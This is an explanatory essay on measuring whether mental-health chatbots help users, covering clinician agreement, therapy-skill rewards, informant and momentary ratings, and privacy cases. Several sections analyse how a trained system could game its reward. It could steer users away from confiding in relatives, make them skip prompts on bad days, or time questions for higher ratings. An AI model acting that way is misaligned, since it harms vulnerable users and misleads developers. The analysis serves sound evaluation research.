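More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped OpenAI update ChatGPT's default model in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Some wrote ideal replies, some rated replies from different models, and some advised on the company's approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to users who showed signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal thoughts or heavy emotional reliance on the chatbot. They found 39% to 52%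 fewer undesirable replies from the updated model, GPT-5, than from the older GPT-4o, depending on the topic. When several experts judged whether a reply was desirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time.

That agreement is hard to interpret, because two clinicians who approve most replies will often agree by accident. Suppose each approves 80 out of 100 replies. If they chose at random, they would both approve about 64 and both reject about 4, so they would agree on 68. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

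κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the raters agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agree. If the two clinicians agree on 77 replies, kappa is (0.77 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.28. If they agree on 71, it is 0.09. But if each had approved 50 replies, chance agreement would be 50%, and agreeing on 77 would give a kappa of 0.54. OpenAI describes the reliability as "fair" but doesn't say what share of replies the clinicians approved, so its percentages could reflect quite different levels of agreement beyond chance.

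The clinicians also reviewed conversations that involved serious mental health situations. A conversation in which a user hides her distress and writes only that she's tired would probably not be among them. The clinicians' ratings can show how well ChatGPT responds to distress it has some chance of noticing, but not how often it misses distress. OpenAI has told its models to pay closer attention to indirect signals of suicide risk, which may help with users who hint at how they feel.

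Clinicians can't read every reply, so the company also uses language models as graders. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that these graders check whether a reply breaks the company's policies. On a deliberately difficult set of mental health conversations, the share of replies that followed these policies rose from 27% with the August version of GPT-5 to 93% with the October version, but neither the graders nor the clinicians checked how any users were doing afterwards.

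### Training on therapy skills

In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) used clinicians' standards as a reward signal. They started with the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which supervisors use to judge therapists who practise CBT. It scores 11 skills, including listening, working with the patient and setting homework, from 0 to 6. Two licensed practitioners used the scale to rate simulated therapy conversations and also flagged four types of safety failure: giving medical advice, and not addressing a crisis, abuse or serious trouble with daily functioning.

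The researchers then gave a language model the same scoring rules and had it act as an automated judge. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to raise this reward:

R = sum of nine skill scores (each from 0 to 1) − 0.1 × number of safety failures

As written, the formula subtracts 0.1 for missing a crisis and adds about 0.17 for gaining one point out of six on a single skill. Even with this small penalty, the average rate of safety failures fell from 0.38 to 0.13, according to the automated judge. Without the penalty, the rate rose to 0.43, so a model can learn to sound more like a skilled therapist while becoming slightly less safe.

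The practitioners then rated 20 conversations from each version without knowing which version produced them. The average skill score rose from 0.15 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rate of safety failures fell from 0.38 to 0.20. The trained model still failed to address a crisis in about a fifth of the conversations, down from half, and it did no better on abuse. Both practitioners are coauthors of the paper, but an outside clinician who rated 20 of the conversations also scored the trained model much higher (0.69 against 0.19).

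This kind of reward has an advantage over one based on the user's mood, because a system doesn't lose points when a good question makes someone sadder. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a simulated patient says that trying to talk about their fears makes them recoil as if they were about to get hurt. The untrained model explains that the brain is trying to protect them, while the trained model asks what thought goes through their mind at that moment. A score based on the tone of the last few messages might penalise that question, but the therapy scale rewards it. If a grieving user mentioned crying every night, training with this reward would encourage the system to ask about those nights.

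However, the reward doesn't depend on whether the question helps, so a system could learn to ask well-phrased questions and set homework that no user ever does. The patients in TherapyGym were language models, and each conversation had only five replies from the therapist. Huang and colleagues caution that the outside clinician's ratings don't show that the model would help real patients.

### What an automated judge inherits

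Training the model took about 18,000 conversations. If rating each one took ten minutes, a practitioner would need 3,000 hours to rate them all, so the researchers had good reason to automate the ratings. The judge's rankings correlated with the practitioners' at 0.56 on average, while the two practitioners' rankings correlated with each other at 0.58. By that standard, the judge was almost as good as another human rater, but it also inherited some of the raters' limitations.

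Where the practitioners disagreed, the judge had no clear standard to follow. They agreed least about guided discovery, the skill of exploring a problem so that patients reach their own conclusions (0.23 on a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, compared with 0.72 for pacing). Huang and colleagues therefore dropped guided discovery and one other skill from the reward. That was sensible, since a model can't learn much from a very noisy score, but guided discovery may be the skill a therapist needs to draw out something a patient is holding back. The trained model did improve on both dropped skills in later tests with new simulated patients, though another developer's model might not.

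Hiring more raters reduces random disagreement. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of k raters is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The practitioners' agreement averaged 0.52, so the average score of four similar raters would have a reliability of about 0.81 (2.08 / 2.56). But that only means another four raters would probably give similar scores. If all of them believe a patient who says "I'm fine", their average will be reliable but wrong, and a judge built to match them will make the same mistake. Comparing the judge with the raters wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would agree.

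An automated judge can also have weaknesses, and a model trained on its scores tends to learn to exploit them. Huang and colleagues checked for an obvious one by adding CBT jargon to the therapist's side of 320 conversations, and the scores didn't go up. They also ran the judge on 133 real counselling sessions that other researchers had labelled as high or low quality. The high-quality sessions averaged 0.41 and the low-quality ones 0.13. These results are encouraging, but the quality labels also describe the session, so a judge could pass both tests and still give high marks to a smooth conversation in which the patient never mentions the worst part of their distress.

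### Rating the person

A clinician has to assess a user to find out whether they have improved, but even trained clinicians often disagree about who is depressed. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) describes tests of the then-new edition of the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses. Two clinicians separately interviewed each patient without knowing of any earlier diagnosis. For major depression, kappa was 0.28 overall and ranged from 0.13 to 0.42 across four sites. For PTSD, it was 0.67.

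With a kappa of 0.28, two clinicians would often disagree. If each diagnosed depression in 30 of the same 100 patients, both would diagnose it in about 15 of them. Each would also diagnose about 15 patients whom the other did not, so only about a third of the roughly 45 patients diagnosed by either clinician would be diagnosed by both.

The trials probably understate how useful clinicians are for this purpose. They used ordinary interviews instead of a fixed list of questions and included patients with several conditions at once. The interviews were between four hours and two weeks apart, according to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part III*, so some patients may have changed or described themselves differently. A yes-or-no diagnosis also makes small disagreements look large, because clinicians who differ only slightly about a patient near the threshold can reach opposite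 diagnoses. A developer would do better to ask for a severity score and have the same clinician, or a group of clinicians, rate each user every time.

If therapy taught patients to play down their distress on questionnaires, and clinicians could notice this, we would expect clinicians to report less improvement than patients do. *Self-reported versus clinician-rated symptoms of depression as outcome measures in psychotherapy research* (Cuijpers, Li and colleagues, 2010) pooled 48 trials, with 2,462 participants, that measured depression using both clinicians' ratings and patients' own. The clinicians' ratings instead showed somewhat more benefit from therapy than the patients' did.

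In a later analysis of 91 trials, the difference was about 0.10 standard deviations when the clinicians didn't know who had received therapy, and about 0.20 when they knew or might have known. Both estimates are uncertain, but the pattern suggests that some clinicians see improvement partly because they expect it. A developer should therefore keep clinicians from knowing which version of a chatbot a user talked to.

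The trials don't rule out patients masking their distress, because clinicians base much of their rating on what patients tell them. Clinicians' and patients' ratings still differ enough to be worth collecting together, as Cuijpers and colleagues recommend, though each may add only a little. *Self-report and clinician-rated measures of depression severity* reports an antidepressant study in which patients' own ratings at the start explained a further 3% to 4% of the variation in clinician-rated outcomes, and clinicians' ratings explained a further 1% of the variation in patient-rated outcomes.

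### When therapists miss what clients report

Therapists can also overlook distress that a client has put in writing. *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (Hannan et al., 2005) compared therapists' predictions with those of a statistical method based on a questionnaire that clients filled in before each session. *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System* (Lambert, 2015) reports that 40 therapists predicted, after every session over three weeks, whether the client would end therapy worse off than at the start. The researchers reminded them that about 8% of clients were likely to end up worse off, but didn't show them the questionnaire scores.

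Of 550 clients, 40 ended therapy worse off. The therapists had predicted this for three clients and were right about one. A trainee made the correct prediction, and the experienced therapists identified none of the clients who got worse. According to Lambert, the statistical method identified 36 of the 40, although that figure doesn't show how many false alarms it raised.

Therapists seem to struggle even to notice when a client already feels worse, which is easier than predicting it. *Do We Know When our Clients Get Worse?* (Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues, 2010) examined therapists' notes from a university counselling centre. The researchers picked 70 sessions before which clients had reported clearly more distress than at their first visit. Only 15 of the notes (21%) mentioned that the client was doing worse. In 41 cases where a client's score had worsened by at least 30 points since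 the previous session, more than twice the usual threshold for a real change, the notes mentioned it in 13 (32%). Some therapists may have noticed a change without writing it down, so these figures are only a rough guide to what they saw.

Both studies checked therapists' judgments against a client questionnaire, which limits what they can show about masking. Lambert, who part-owns the company that sells the questionnaire, writes that it reflects the disturbance a person is "currently experiencing or willing to report". A client who felt worse but hid it on the form would count as stable, and a therapist who noticed she was worse would be marked wrong. So the studies show that therapists can miss distress that clients are willing to report on the form. They don't test whether therapists can detect distress that clients hide there too, though it would be surprising if they were better at that.

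The therapists in these studies were also judging their own clients, which may have made them too hopeful. In surveys that Lambert cites, therapists believe about 85% of their patients have a good outcome, while measured rates are closer to two thirds in clinical trials and one third in ordinary care. A clinician assessing a chatbot's users has less reason to be hopeful, but she might meet each user only once or twice, and some clients need weeks to trust a therapist enough to mention suicidal thoughts.

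Clinical interviews also take a lot of clinicians' time. Detecting an effect as small as the one in Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial requires about 4,360 people in each of two groups. Interviewing everyone for half an hour at the end would take 4,360 clinician hours and give the developer only one comparison between two versions. Interviews are therefore much better suited to checking a sample of users than to supplying a reward for every conversation.

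### What relatives and friends notice

People close to a user see much more of her than a clinician can, and they see her when she isn't being assessed. But informants, who are relatives, friends or others reporting on how someone is doing, agree only moderately with the people they describe. ASEBA's *Multiple Informants Are Needed to Assess Adult Psychopathology* summarises a 2005 meta-analysis by Achenbach and colleagues, in which adults' reports of their own problems correlated with informants' reports at an average of 0.30 when the two used different questionnaires.

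Agreement seems to be better when both people answer similar questions. *Collateral reports and cross-informant agreement* found an average correlation of 0.47 between self-ratings and informants' ratings among 8,302 adults in 14 societies. With that correlation, a woman who rates her problems two standard deviations above average would typically be rated less than one standard deviation above average by someone who knows her. Adults also reported more problems on average than their informants did. So a relative usually notices less than the person is willing to write on a research questionnaire, and a developer can't treat the relative's rating as an accurate measure of what a user is hiding.

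Relatives can miss even suicidal thoughts. In *Parent-adolescent Agreement About Adolescents’ Suicidal Thoughts*, Jones, Boyd and colleagues interviewed 5,137 adolescents aged 11 to 17 and, in nearly all cases, a parent or stepparent. Half of the parents whose children reported ever having thought about killing themselves were unaware of it. But when parents reported that their child had had such thoughts, 48% of the adolescents denied it. Some of those adolescents may have been hiding their thoughts from the interviewer, while others may have forgotten them or never had them.

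*Discordance Between Thoughts of Death and Suicidal Ideation Among Latinx Youth* gives a full breakdown for thoughts of death in a group of young people and their caregivers.

| | Young person reported thoughts of death | Young person did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caregiver reported them | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| Caregiver did not | 17.5% | 70.0% |

The pairs agreed 76.7% of the time, but they would have agreed about 69% of the time by chance because most people reported no problem, so kappa was only 0.24. In most of the pairs that agreed, neither person reported a problem.

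Asking the caregivers was still useful. The young people's answers alone would have picked out 24.2% of the pairs, and adding the caregivers' answers raises that to 30%. In the extra 5.8%, some young people may have been hiding something, and a chatbot that asked only its users would miss them. Some caregivers may also have misread a bad mood. Asking only the caregivers would have missed nearly three quarters of the young people who reported such thoughts.

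Parents with more reason to worry may notice more, but not enough to replace asking the adolescent directly. *Depression and suicidal behavior in adolescents*, a small study, found that parents identified about 13 of the 23 adolescents who reported suicidal thoughts or behaviour. These studies all concern young people and the adults who look after them. An adult user can presumably hide much more from a friend she sees twice a month.

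### Why disagreement can help

Reports from two careful informants can correlate weakly because the informants see a person in different settings, and people behave differently in each. A colleague may know that the nurse is good with patients and not worry about her, while her husband knows that she has stopped answering her mother's calls. Both could be right, and averaging their answers would hide the difference between how she behaves at work and with her family.

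The same is true of a user and her husband. Suppose a woman's felt distress is 8, and at first she hides a quarter of it from the app and half of it from her husband. The table lists how much distress she would show each of them after several possible changes.

| What changes | Felt distress | Distress the app sees | Distress her husband sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 8 | 6 | 4 |
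| Her distress halves | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| She hides three quarters from the app | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| She hides three quarters from both | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| She feels slightly better and tells her husband everything | 7 | 5.25 | 7 |

When she starts hiding more from the app alone, the app's score falls by four points while her husband's stays the same. A developer who saw both scores would have a reason to look more closely. When she hides more from both of them, both scores fall, much as they do when her distress really halves. Disagreement between the scores can therefore reveal masking, but she may still be masking when they agree.

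In real families, the husband's rating might also stay the same because he hasn't noticed that she feels better. A developer could reduce this problem by randomly giving users one of two versions of a chatbot and comparing the groups. If users of one version reported much more improvement than users of the other, but relatives' ratings didn't differ between the groups, masking would be one plausible explanation. With correlations between 0.3 and 0.5, this comparison needs many pairs of users and relatives, and developers can use it to learn something about a version of the chatbot but very little about any single user.

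### The appeal of a quieter person

The last row of the table shows the most troubling problem with rewarding a system for relatives' ratings. The woman feels better and has told her husband how bad things are, which many therapists would see as progress. But he now sees distress of 7 instead of 4, so he would probably report that she has got worse, and a system rewarded for his rating would lose three points for helping her confide in him.

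Informants can also have a personal stake in how they rate the user. A husband may be relieved when his wife stops crying at dinner, and if he rates how she seems, she will score better once she hides her grief. A parent may prefer a teenager who no longer argues, and a controlling partner may see any sign of independence as a symptom. In each case, the informant can answer sincerely and still reward the system for making the user easier to live with.

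A chatbot trained on such ratings could learn to encourage this. It might suggest that her husband already has a lot to deal with, or that she should talk to the chatbot first and save the evenings for happier subjects. That advice would probably persuade many users, since they often turn to AI to avoid burdening anyone. Her messages to the chatbot might become more open, so a developer who looked only at the chats would see nothing wrong.

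None of the studies above trained a chatbot on relatives' ratings, so we don't know how strong this effect would be. Asking relatives about specific events might weaken it. For example, training on answers to "Has she talked to you about her sister this week?" would reward openness more than training on answers to "How has she seemed?" But training on any question with a preferred answer rewards whatever produces that answer, so the chatbot could also learn to push people into conversations they aren't ready for.

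### ChatGPT's trusted contacts

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (May 2026) announced a feature that lets an adult user nominate one other adult they trust, who has a week to accept the invitation. If automated systems detect that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to reach out to that person and suggests ways to start the conversation.

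A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the situation, and OpenAI aims to finish this review in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in on the user. The message doesn't include any of the conversation. Users can change or remove their contact at any time, and contacts can remove themselves.

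This makes Trusted Contact an alerting tool. Information goes from the company to the contact, and OpenAI describes no step in which the contact rates how the user is doing. The feature could help someone who tells ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts but has told nobody at home. It can't do much for someone who also hides those thoughts from ChatGPT, because the alert depends on what the user writes. Some users may also choose softer words to keep their contact from being alerted, though they can avoid this problem by not naming a contact.

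At present, a user has reason to choose as her contact the person she would want beside her in a crisis. If OpenAI also asked that person to rate her in a monthly form and used the ratings in training, she might choose someone who notices less, or act more cheerful around the person she chose. The ratings would also leave out people who have nobody to nominate, and they may be among the users who rely on a chatbot most.

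An alert would also distort the rating that follows it. Suppose a contact who thought the user was doing well receives a message that she has talked about harming herself. He checks in, learns how bad things have been, and gives her a much worse rating that month. The alert worked as intended, but the conversation that led to it would be counted in training as a failure. The policy could drift towards replies that keep users from saying anything that would trigger an alert. OpenAI could leave out ratings given soon after an alert, but then it would lose information about the users in the most danger.

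## Do repeated questions in daily life catch what conversations miss?

A developer could also ask users how they feel when they aren't talking to the chatbot. Psychologists use ecological momentary assessment (EMA) to repeatedly ask people short questions about their current feelings or activity during ordinary life. With EMA, a developer would have dozens of readings a month from each user instead of one.

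### Prompts, wording and averages

Schedules differ in how often the phone sends questions and what triggers them. The depression app Moodpath presents three questions and a mood rating three times a day for two weeks, according to *Screening accuracy of a 14-day smartphone ambulatory assessment of depression symptoms*. *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults* describes a more frequent schedule for 626 Europeans, whose phones sent questions seven times a day at random moments, and again when a Fitbit detected 20 minutes of sitting or five minutes of walking.

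Random timing matters because the answers are supposed to be a fair sample of someone's day. Most of us would pick a quiet moment to answer if we could, and *Do delayed responses introduce bias in ecological momentary assessment?* points out that letting people choose when to answer can bias the sample.

The wording of a question determines how much people have to remember. "How do you feel right now?" requires no memory, but if no prompts are sent overnight, it will miss someone crying at 3 a.m. A question about the past 24 hours covers the night but reintroduces some of the memory error that EMA is meant to avoid. That error is still smaller than the error in questionnaires covering weeks or months, according to Henry, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *Adherence to ecological momentary assessment studies in children and adolescents with psychopathology*.

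Researchers then summarise the answers as an average and a measure of how much they vary. Two people can both average 5 out of 10, one because every day is a 5 and the other because she swings between 2 and 8. More prompts make the average more precise. If someone's ratings have a standard deviation of 2.4, an average of ten prompts will typically be off by about 0.8 points and an average of 40 by about 0.4. These figures assume that moods at different prompts are unrelated, but moods a few hours apart usually are related, so the real errors are somewhat larger.

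### More distress on the phone than on paper

Asking people soon after an experience should reduce memory errors, since they don't have to summarize two weeks of moods from memory. Asking outside the conversation may also reduce the wish to please, because a low rating is less likely to feel like a complaint about the last reply.

In the best-known comparison, *Utilizing a Personal Smartphone Custom App to Assess the Patient Health Questionnaire-9*, Torous, Staples and colleagues (2015) gave an app to only 13 outpatients with major depression for about a month. Three times a day, the app asked about the previous 24 hours, using three questions drawn at random from a standard nine-question depression questionnaire. The patients also filled in the full questionnaire on paper at the start and end. Their app scores averaged 3 points higher than their paper scores on a scale of 0 to 27, though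 the two correlated strongly (0.84). Nine of the 13 rated their suicidal thoughts at 2 or 3 out of 3 at least once on the app, but none did on paper.

That last contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the app gave patients more chances to report suicidal thoughts. It asked each patient about them roughly 30 times, and at the study's response rate they would have answered about 23 times, compared with twice on paper. The paper form also asks how often a symptom occurred over two weeks, so one terrible afternoon has little effect on the answer. More answers also mean more chances for mistakes. If 2% of answers to that question were mistakes, someone with no suicidal thoughts would have a 37% chance of reporting them at least once in 23 answers. The 3-point difference in average scores is harder to explain by the number of questions, but it could still reflect the app's shorter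 recall period.

The patients also knew that nobody would monitor their answers during the month and that they would review them with their clinician at the end. A support system that responded immediately to a low rating would give its users less reason to be candid than this app did.

Larger studies of suicidal thoughts have since used the method. Kivelä, van der Does and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Miss the Moment*, found 23 of them, many tracking how risk changes over hours or days. In a later interview study, *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, one participant had attempted suicide twice during the monitoring and had reported a plan beforehand both times. So some people will report the most serious kind of distress on a phone. These studies did not compare phone questions with chatbot conversations, so it is unknown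 whether the same people would have told a chatbot less.

Frequent questions also invite careless answers. Torous and colleagues sometimes asked patients whether they were feeling depressed and sometimes whether they were not, partly to check that the answers were valid. Someone who taps the same number every time to clear the notification will contradict herself.

### Who goes quiet

Participants in EMA studies answer roughly four in five prompts, a rate known as compliance. *Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment Among Patients With Cancer* pooled 23 studies and found average compliance of 78.6%, but the rate in a new study could be anywhere from 49% to 93%. *Participant Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment in Movement Behavior Research* reports a mean of 80.6% across 48 studies of adolescents and young adults. At least 13 of those studies excluded some participants,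 often for answering too few prompts, which raises the mean.

Compliance tends to be worse among the people whose answers a support system would need most. Henry and colleagues combined 130 studies with 14,400 young people. Those with psychological problems answered less than the 80% of prompts typical of healthy young people, and 12% of them dropped out. The 626 Europeans answered only 63% of their prompts, and fewer at weekends and later in the day. Answers also dwindle over time, and *Use of Electronic Ecological Momentary Assessment Methodologies in Physical Activity, Sedentary Behavior* cites a study in which the response rate fell from 40% in the first week to 19% in the third. Torous's patients got $50 if they completed at least 70% of their surveys, an incentive that ordinary app users lack.

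People usually miss prompts for ordinary reasons. In *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment (EMA)*, 58 people who had answered questions about suicidal thoughts for three weeks explained why they missed some. Two thirds had been busy, and a fifth had not had their phone. But being busy can be related to mood. *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment* gives the example of someone who ignores a prompt during a marital dispute. The interview study concluded that people are likely to leave prompts unanswered in a suicidal crisis because they become less able and less willing to respond. People may also choose not to answer if they know that someone will act on their answers.

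Two studies, however, found no clear link between suicidal thoughts or behavior and missed surveys. In *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation*, German psychotherapy outpatients answered 85% of prompts over a week, and earlier suicidal thoughts did not predict which prompts they missed. *Smartphone-Measured Sleep Health Risk Factors Detect Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors Among Adolescents* followed 145 adolescents, who completed only about 38% of their weekly surveys. The 11 who had a suicidal crisis or attempt missed about as many as the others, but that group was too small to rule out a sizeable link.

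The German result is reassuring about people who feel bad for days, but it can't show whether people skip prompts during a single bad hour. Suppose someone's distress is 3 at noon and 8 at four o'clock, and she skips the four o'clock prompt. The record contains a 3 followed by a gap, just as it would if she had been in a meeting. Researchers can compare the missed prompt only with her earlier answers, so they can't tell that her distress had risen.

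### Three skipped prompts

Suppose a phone prompts a user to rate her distress ten times. Her true distress is 3 on six of those occasions and 8 on the other four, so her average is (6 × 3 + 4 × 8) / 10 = 5.0. If she skips three of the four prompts when her distress is 8, her recorded ratings are six 3s and one 8, which average 26 / 7, or about 3.7. She also looks steadier, because the standard deviation of her ratings drops from 2.4 to 1.7.

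The size of the error depends on how many prompts she misses and how much worse she feels when she misses them:

true average − recorded average = share missed × (average when silent − average when answering)

Here that is 0.3 × (8 − 3.7), or about 1.3 points. The table compares this with other ways to lower the recorded average.

| What happens | Prompts answered | True average | Recorded average |
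| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She answers everything | 10 of 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| She skips two bad moments | 8 of 10 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| She skips three bad moments | 7 of 10 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| The system asks only at her six better moments | 6 of 6 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| The system eases each bad moment from 8 to 6 | 10 of 10 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Three skipped prompts raise the system's score more than a real improvement in every bad moment would. Even when users answer 80% of prompts, which most researchers would consider good, the record can be off by 0.7 points. The largest error occurs when users answer every prompt, because the system never asked during a bad moment.

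A policy could teach users to ignore prompts when they feel bad by following each low rating with six more questions or a crisis message. If training used only the answered prompts, the replies that drove users to stop answering would look successful. A policy that controlled the schedule could also learn that questions after lunch on Saturday get higher ratings than questions on Sunday night.

Missing answers are hard to fill in. If the three missing answers could each be anything from 0 to 10, the user's true average is between 2.6 and 5.6, so the developer can't tell whether she has improved since a month when it was 5.0. Counting every skipped prompt as an 8 has the same drawback as counting a refusal to answer as distress, since it would penalise the system even when she skipped a prompt because she was swimming.

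### Learning from stress ratings

Several small systems have already learned from ratings of this kind. *PopTherapy* (Paredes, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that turned popular web apps into short stress exercises and learned which ones suited which person and moment. After four weeks, participants reported fewer depression-related symptoms and more awareness of their stress. The system used a bandit algorithm, which mostly picks the options that have earned the most reward but still tries others. *Improving Engagement and Efficacy of mHealth Micro-Interventions for Stress Coping* (Ben Yehuda, Gilad-Bachrach and Udi, 2024) reports that people lost interest as the system kept repeating exercises.

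A successor called Home Sweet Office offered exercises to online workers through their browser. In *Just Do Something*, Tong, Mauriello and colleagues (2023) rewarded its bandit with the user's rating of the change in stress straight after each exercise, from "much worse" (−2) to "much better" (+2). Among 58 people, the bandit's choices reduced stress in the moment more than random ones did, and about as much as activities that people thought of themselves. After four weeks, none of the groups using the app had improved more than a control group on depression, anxiety or sleep. That comparison included only nine people from the bandit group, so it could easily have missed a benefit. But the result resembles that of the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which gains in mood after each chat did not lead to better emotional health.

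These ratings also lack much of EMA's appeal. Users answer right after the system's own exercise, when the wish to be polite is probably strongest, and in Home Sweet Office they chose when to start.

Ben Yehuda and colleagues tested a WhatsApp chatbot that sent one-minute exercises to 29 parents of young children and asked about their stress before each exercise and ten minutes after it. The system learned which exercises to send, using the drop in stress as the reward, and its choices did better than random ones. A separate model timed the messages, using phone sensor data and the parents' past replies to predict when they were likely to accept. If a parent didn't reply within an hour, the system recorded that moment as bad timing.

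This is sensible for delivering exercises, since people can't benefit from one they ignore. As a way of measuring distress, it has the flaw described in the table's fourth row. If parents tended to ignore the chatbot when a bedtime was going badly, the model would learn to stop prompting them at bedtime, and the recorded stress would miss the worst part of the day. The parents took up only 51% of the 1,207 prompts, so the model had many missed prompts to learn from, and the parents' stress at those times is unknown.

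### What StayWell's algorithm optimised

The largest of these trials tested StayWell, a 60-day programme of text messages with tips from CBT and a related therapy. Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues analysed 1,121 American adults in three randomly assigned groups (*Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, 2025). One group got tips chosen by an algorithm, another got random tips, and the control group got none. Everyone received a daily text with the question "What is your mood right now from 1 to 9?"

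The algorithm was designed to raise that mood rating. Each morning, it updated a separate statistical model for each person, then chose one of six kinds of tip, or no tip, and one of three time windows between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. The reward did not include depression or anxiety scores, so the questionnaires at the end measured outcomes the algorithm was not optimizing.

Across all three groups, depression fell by 25% and anxiety by 24%, with no significant difference between the groups. Depression fell by 27% with the algorithm, 23% with random tips and 24% with no tips. The difference in anxiety came close to significance (p = 0.053). People with milder depression did better with the algorithm than with random tips, but the researchers ran that comparison only after seeing the main result. They compared the groups on the questionnaires and not on the mood ratings, so the trial can't show whether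 the algorithm raised its reward without reducing symptoms.

Arévalo Avalos and colleagues think the daily question, the one thing all three groups shared, may have caused the improvement, because noticing one's moods is a common part of CBT. Regression to the mean could also produce much the same result. People who started with a depression score of 10 or more improved by 4.5 points, while those below 10 improved by only 0.5. The trial had no group that was left alone, so it can't separate the two explanations.

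Other evidence on whether repeated questions change mood is mixed. Of the 58 people who had answered questions about suicidal thoughts, 22% said answering improved their mood and 22% said it worsened their mood. *Reactivity to smartphone-based ecological momentary assessment of depressive symptoms (MoodMonitor)* describes a randomised trial designed to test directly whether repeated questions have an effect.

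StayWell's timing is a bigger concern. The mood question went out three hours after the tip, so by choosing when to send a tip, the algorithm also chose when to ask about mood. *Personalizing digital mental health* (Figueroa, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 373 people who got random tips. Mood ratings were 0.086 points higher when the tip went out between 3 and 6 p.m., while no kind of tip raised them by more than 0.053 points on average. The benefit of the later window did not depend on the kind of tip, which suggests that it came from when people answered. An algorithm could therefore raise ratings more by asking in the evening than by finding the best kind of tip for everyone.

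Tips about building skills or handling relationships seemed to help people in poorer health when sent in the morning. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues report which kinds of tip the algorithm chose but not which time windows, so it is unclear whether the algorithm used the evening ratings.

The trial also gives rare experimental evidence that a system's messages affect how often people answer. The control group answered 81% of the mood questions, while people whose tips the algorithm chose answered 74%. People who got an automatic comment after every rating answered 76%, compared with 80% for those who got one a third of the time. Nobody knows how people felt when they didn't answer, but suppose the control group's ratings averaged 6.2, and the extra seven answers per hundred questions that the algorithm's group skipped would have averaged 4.2. Leaving those out would raise the recorded average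 by about 0.2 points, over three times the largest average effect of any kind of tip.

Sending the mood question at a random time that the algorithm can't influence would remove the advantage of asking in the evening, but users could still ignore the question on their worst days.

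## What do these signals cost in privacy?

To catch distress that users hide, developers generally have to collect more data about them and keep it for longer. A thumbs-up reveals little about a single conversation, and a developer can delete it after a round of training. StayWell, by contrast, needed a dated record of each participant's mood for 60 days. The table lists roughly the minimum data that each kind of signal requires.

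| Signal | What the developer collects | Who else learns something | How long the developer must keep it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End-of-chat rating | One number for one conversation | Nobody | Until the next round of training |
| Questionnaire three months later | Symptom scores, and an identity that links them to earlier chats | Anyone who shares her inbox | At least three months |
| Phone and wearable data | Sleep, movement, calls and perhaps sounds at home | Possibly the maker of the phone or watch | Several weeks, to learn what is normal for her |
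| Clinician's interview | A detailed account of her symptoms | The clinician | From the first interview to the last |
| Relative's or friend's rating | His contact details and his opinion of her | The relative or friend, who learns that she uses the service | From the first rating to the last |
| Brief questions in daily life | Dozens of moods with exact times | Anyone who sees her screen | Several weeks |

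A developer can store later outcomes under a random code instead of a name, but someone has to hold the key that links the code to the chats. The chats alone may also identify a user if she mentions her ward, her town and her sister's death. Sensor data can also identify people: Xu and colleagues could often match days of a student's data to the right yearly record. A microphone that measures how much the user talks also picks up her husband, who never signed up. Asking him for a rating would reveal that she uses the service. With ChatGPT's trusted contacts, the user chooses who learns this.

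### Two cases of reuse

The online counselling company BetterHelp used a questionnaire to ask new clients about depression, suicidal thoughts and medication, much like the information a developer would collect to measure outcomes. In March 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused the company of sharing questionnaire information, email addresses and IP addresses with Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising, after promising to keep health data private. BetterHelp allegedly told Facebook which people had been in therapy before so that Facebook could show BetterHelp's advertisements to similar people. The FTC said this helped bring in tens of thousands of paying users, and that BetterHelp set no limits on what the recipients could do with the data.

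In July 2023 the FTC finalised an order under which BetterHelp paid $7.8 million for partial refunds. The company may no longer share health data for advertising, must tell recipients to delete what they received, and must follow a schedule that limits how long it keeps personal data. According to Fortune (2023), BetterHelp said the settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing.

The second case is closer to AI training. Crisis Text Line, a US nonprofit that supports people in crisis by text message, shared anonymised conversations with Loris.ai, which built software to help customer service agents read customers' feelings. According to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*, Loris advertised that its AI drew on nearly 200 million messages. According to Silicon Republic's summary of a Politico investigation, the helpline held a stake in Loris, which had promised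 it a share of revenue, and the two had the same chief executive for at least a year and a half.

Trujillo (2025), Crisis Text Line's later chief executive, defends its record in the letter *Response From Crisis Text Line*, writing that Loris had no access to the data after early 2020, that the helpline cut all ties in 2022, and that it never gained financially. The promised revenue may simply never have arrived. Texters got a link to the privacy policy at the start of each conversation and had to accept the policy to use the service. They can have their records deleted by texting DELETE, though this doesn't by itself undo what a model has already learned from those records.

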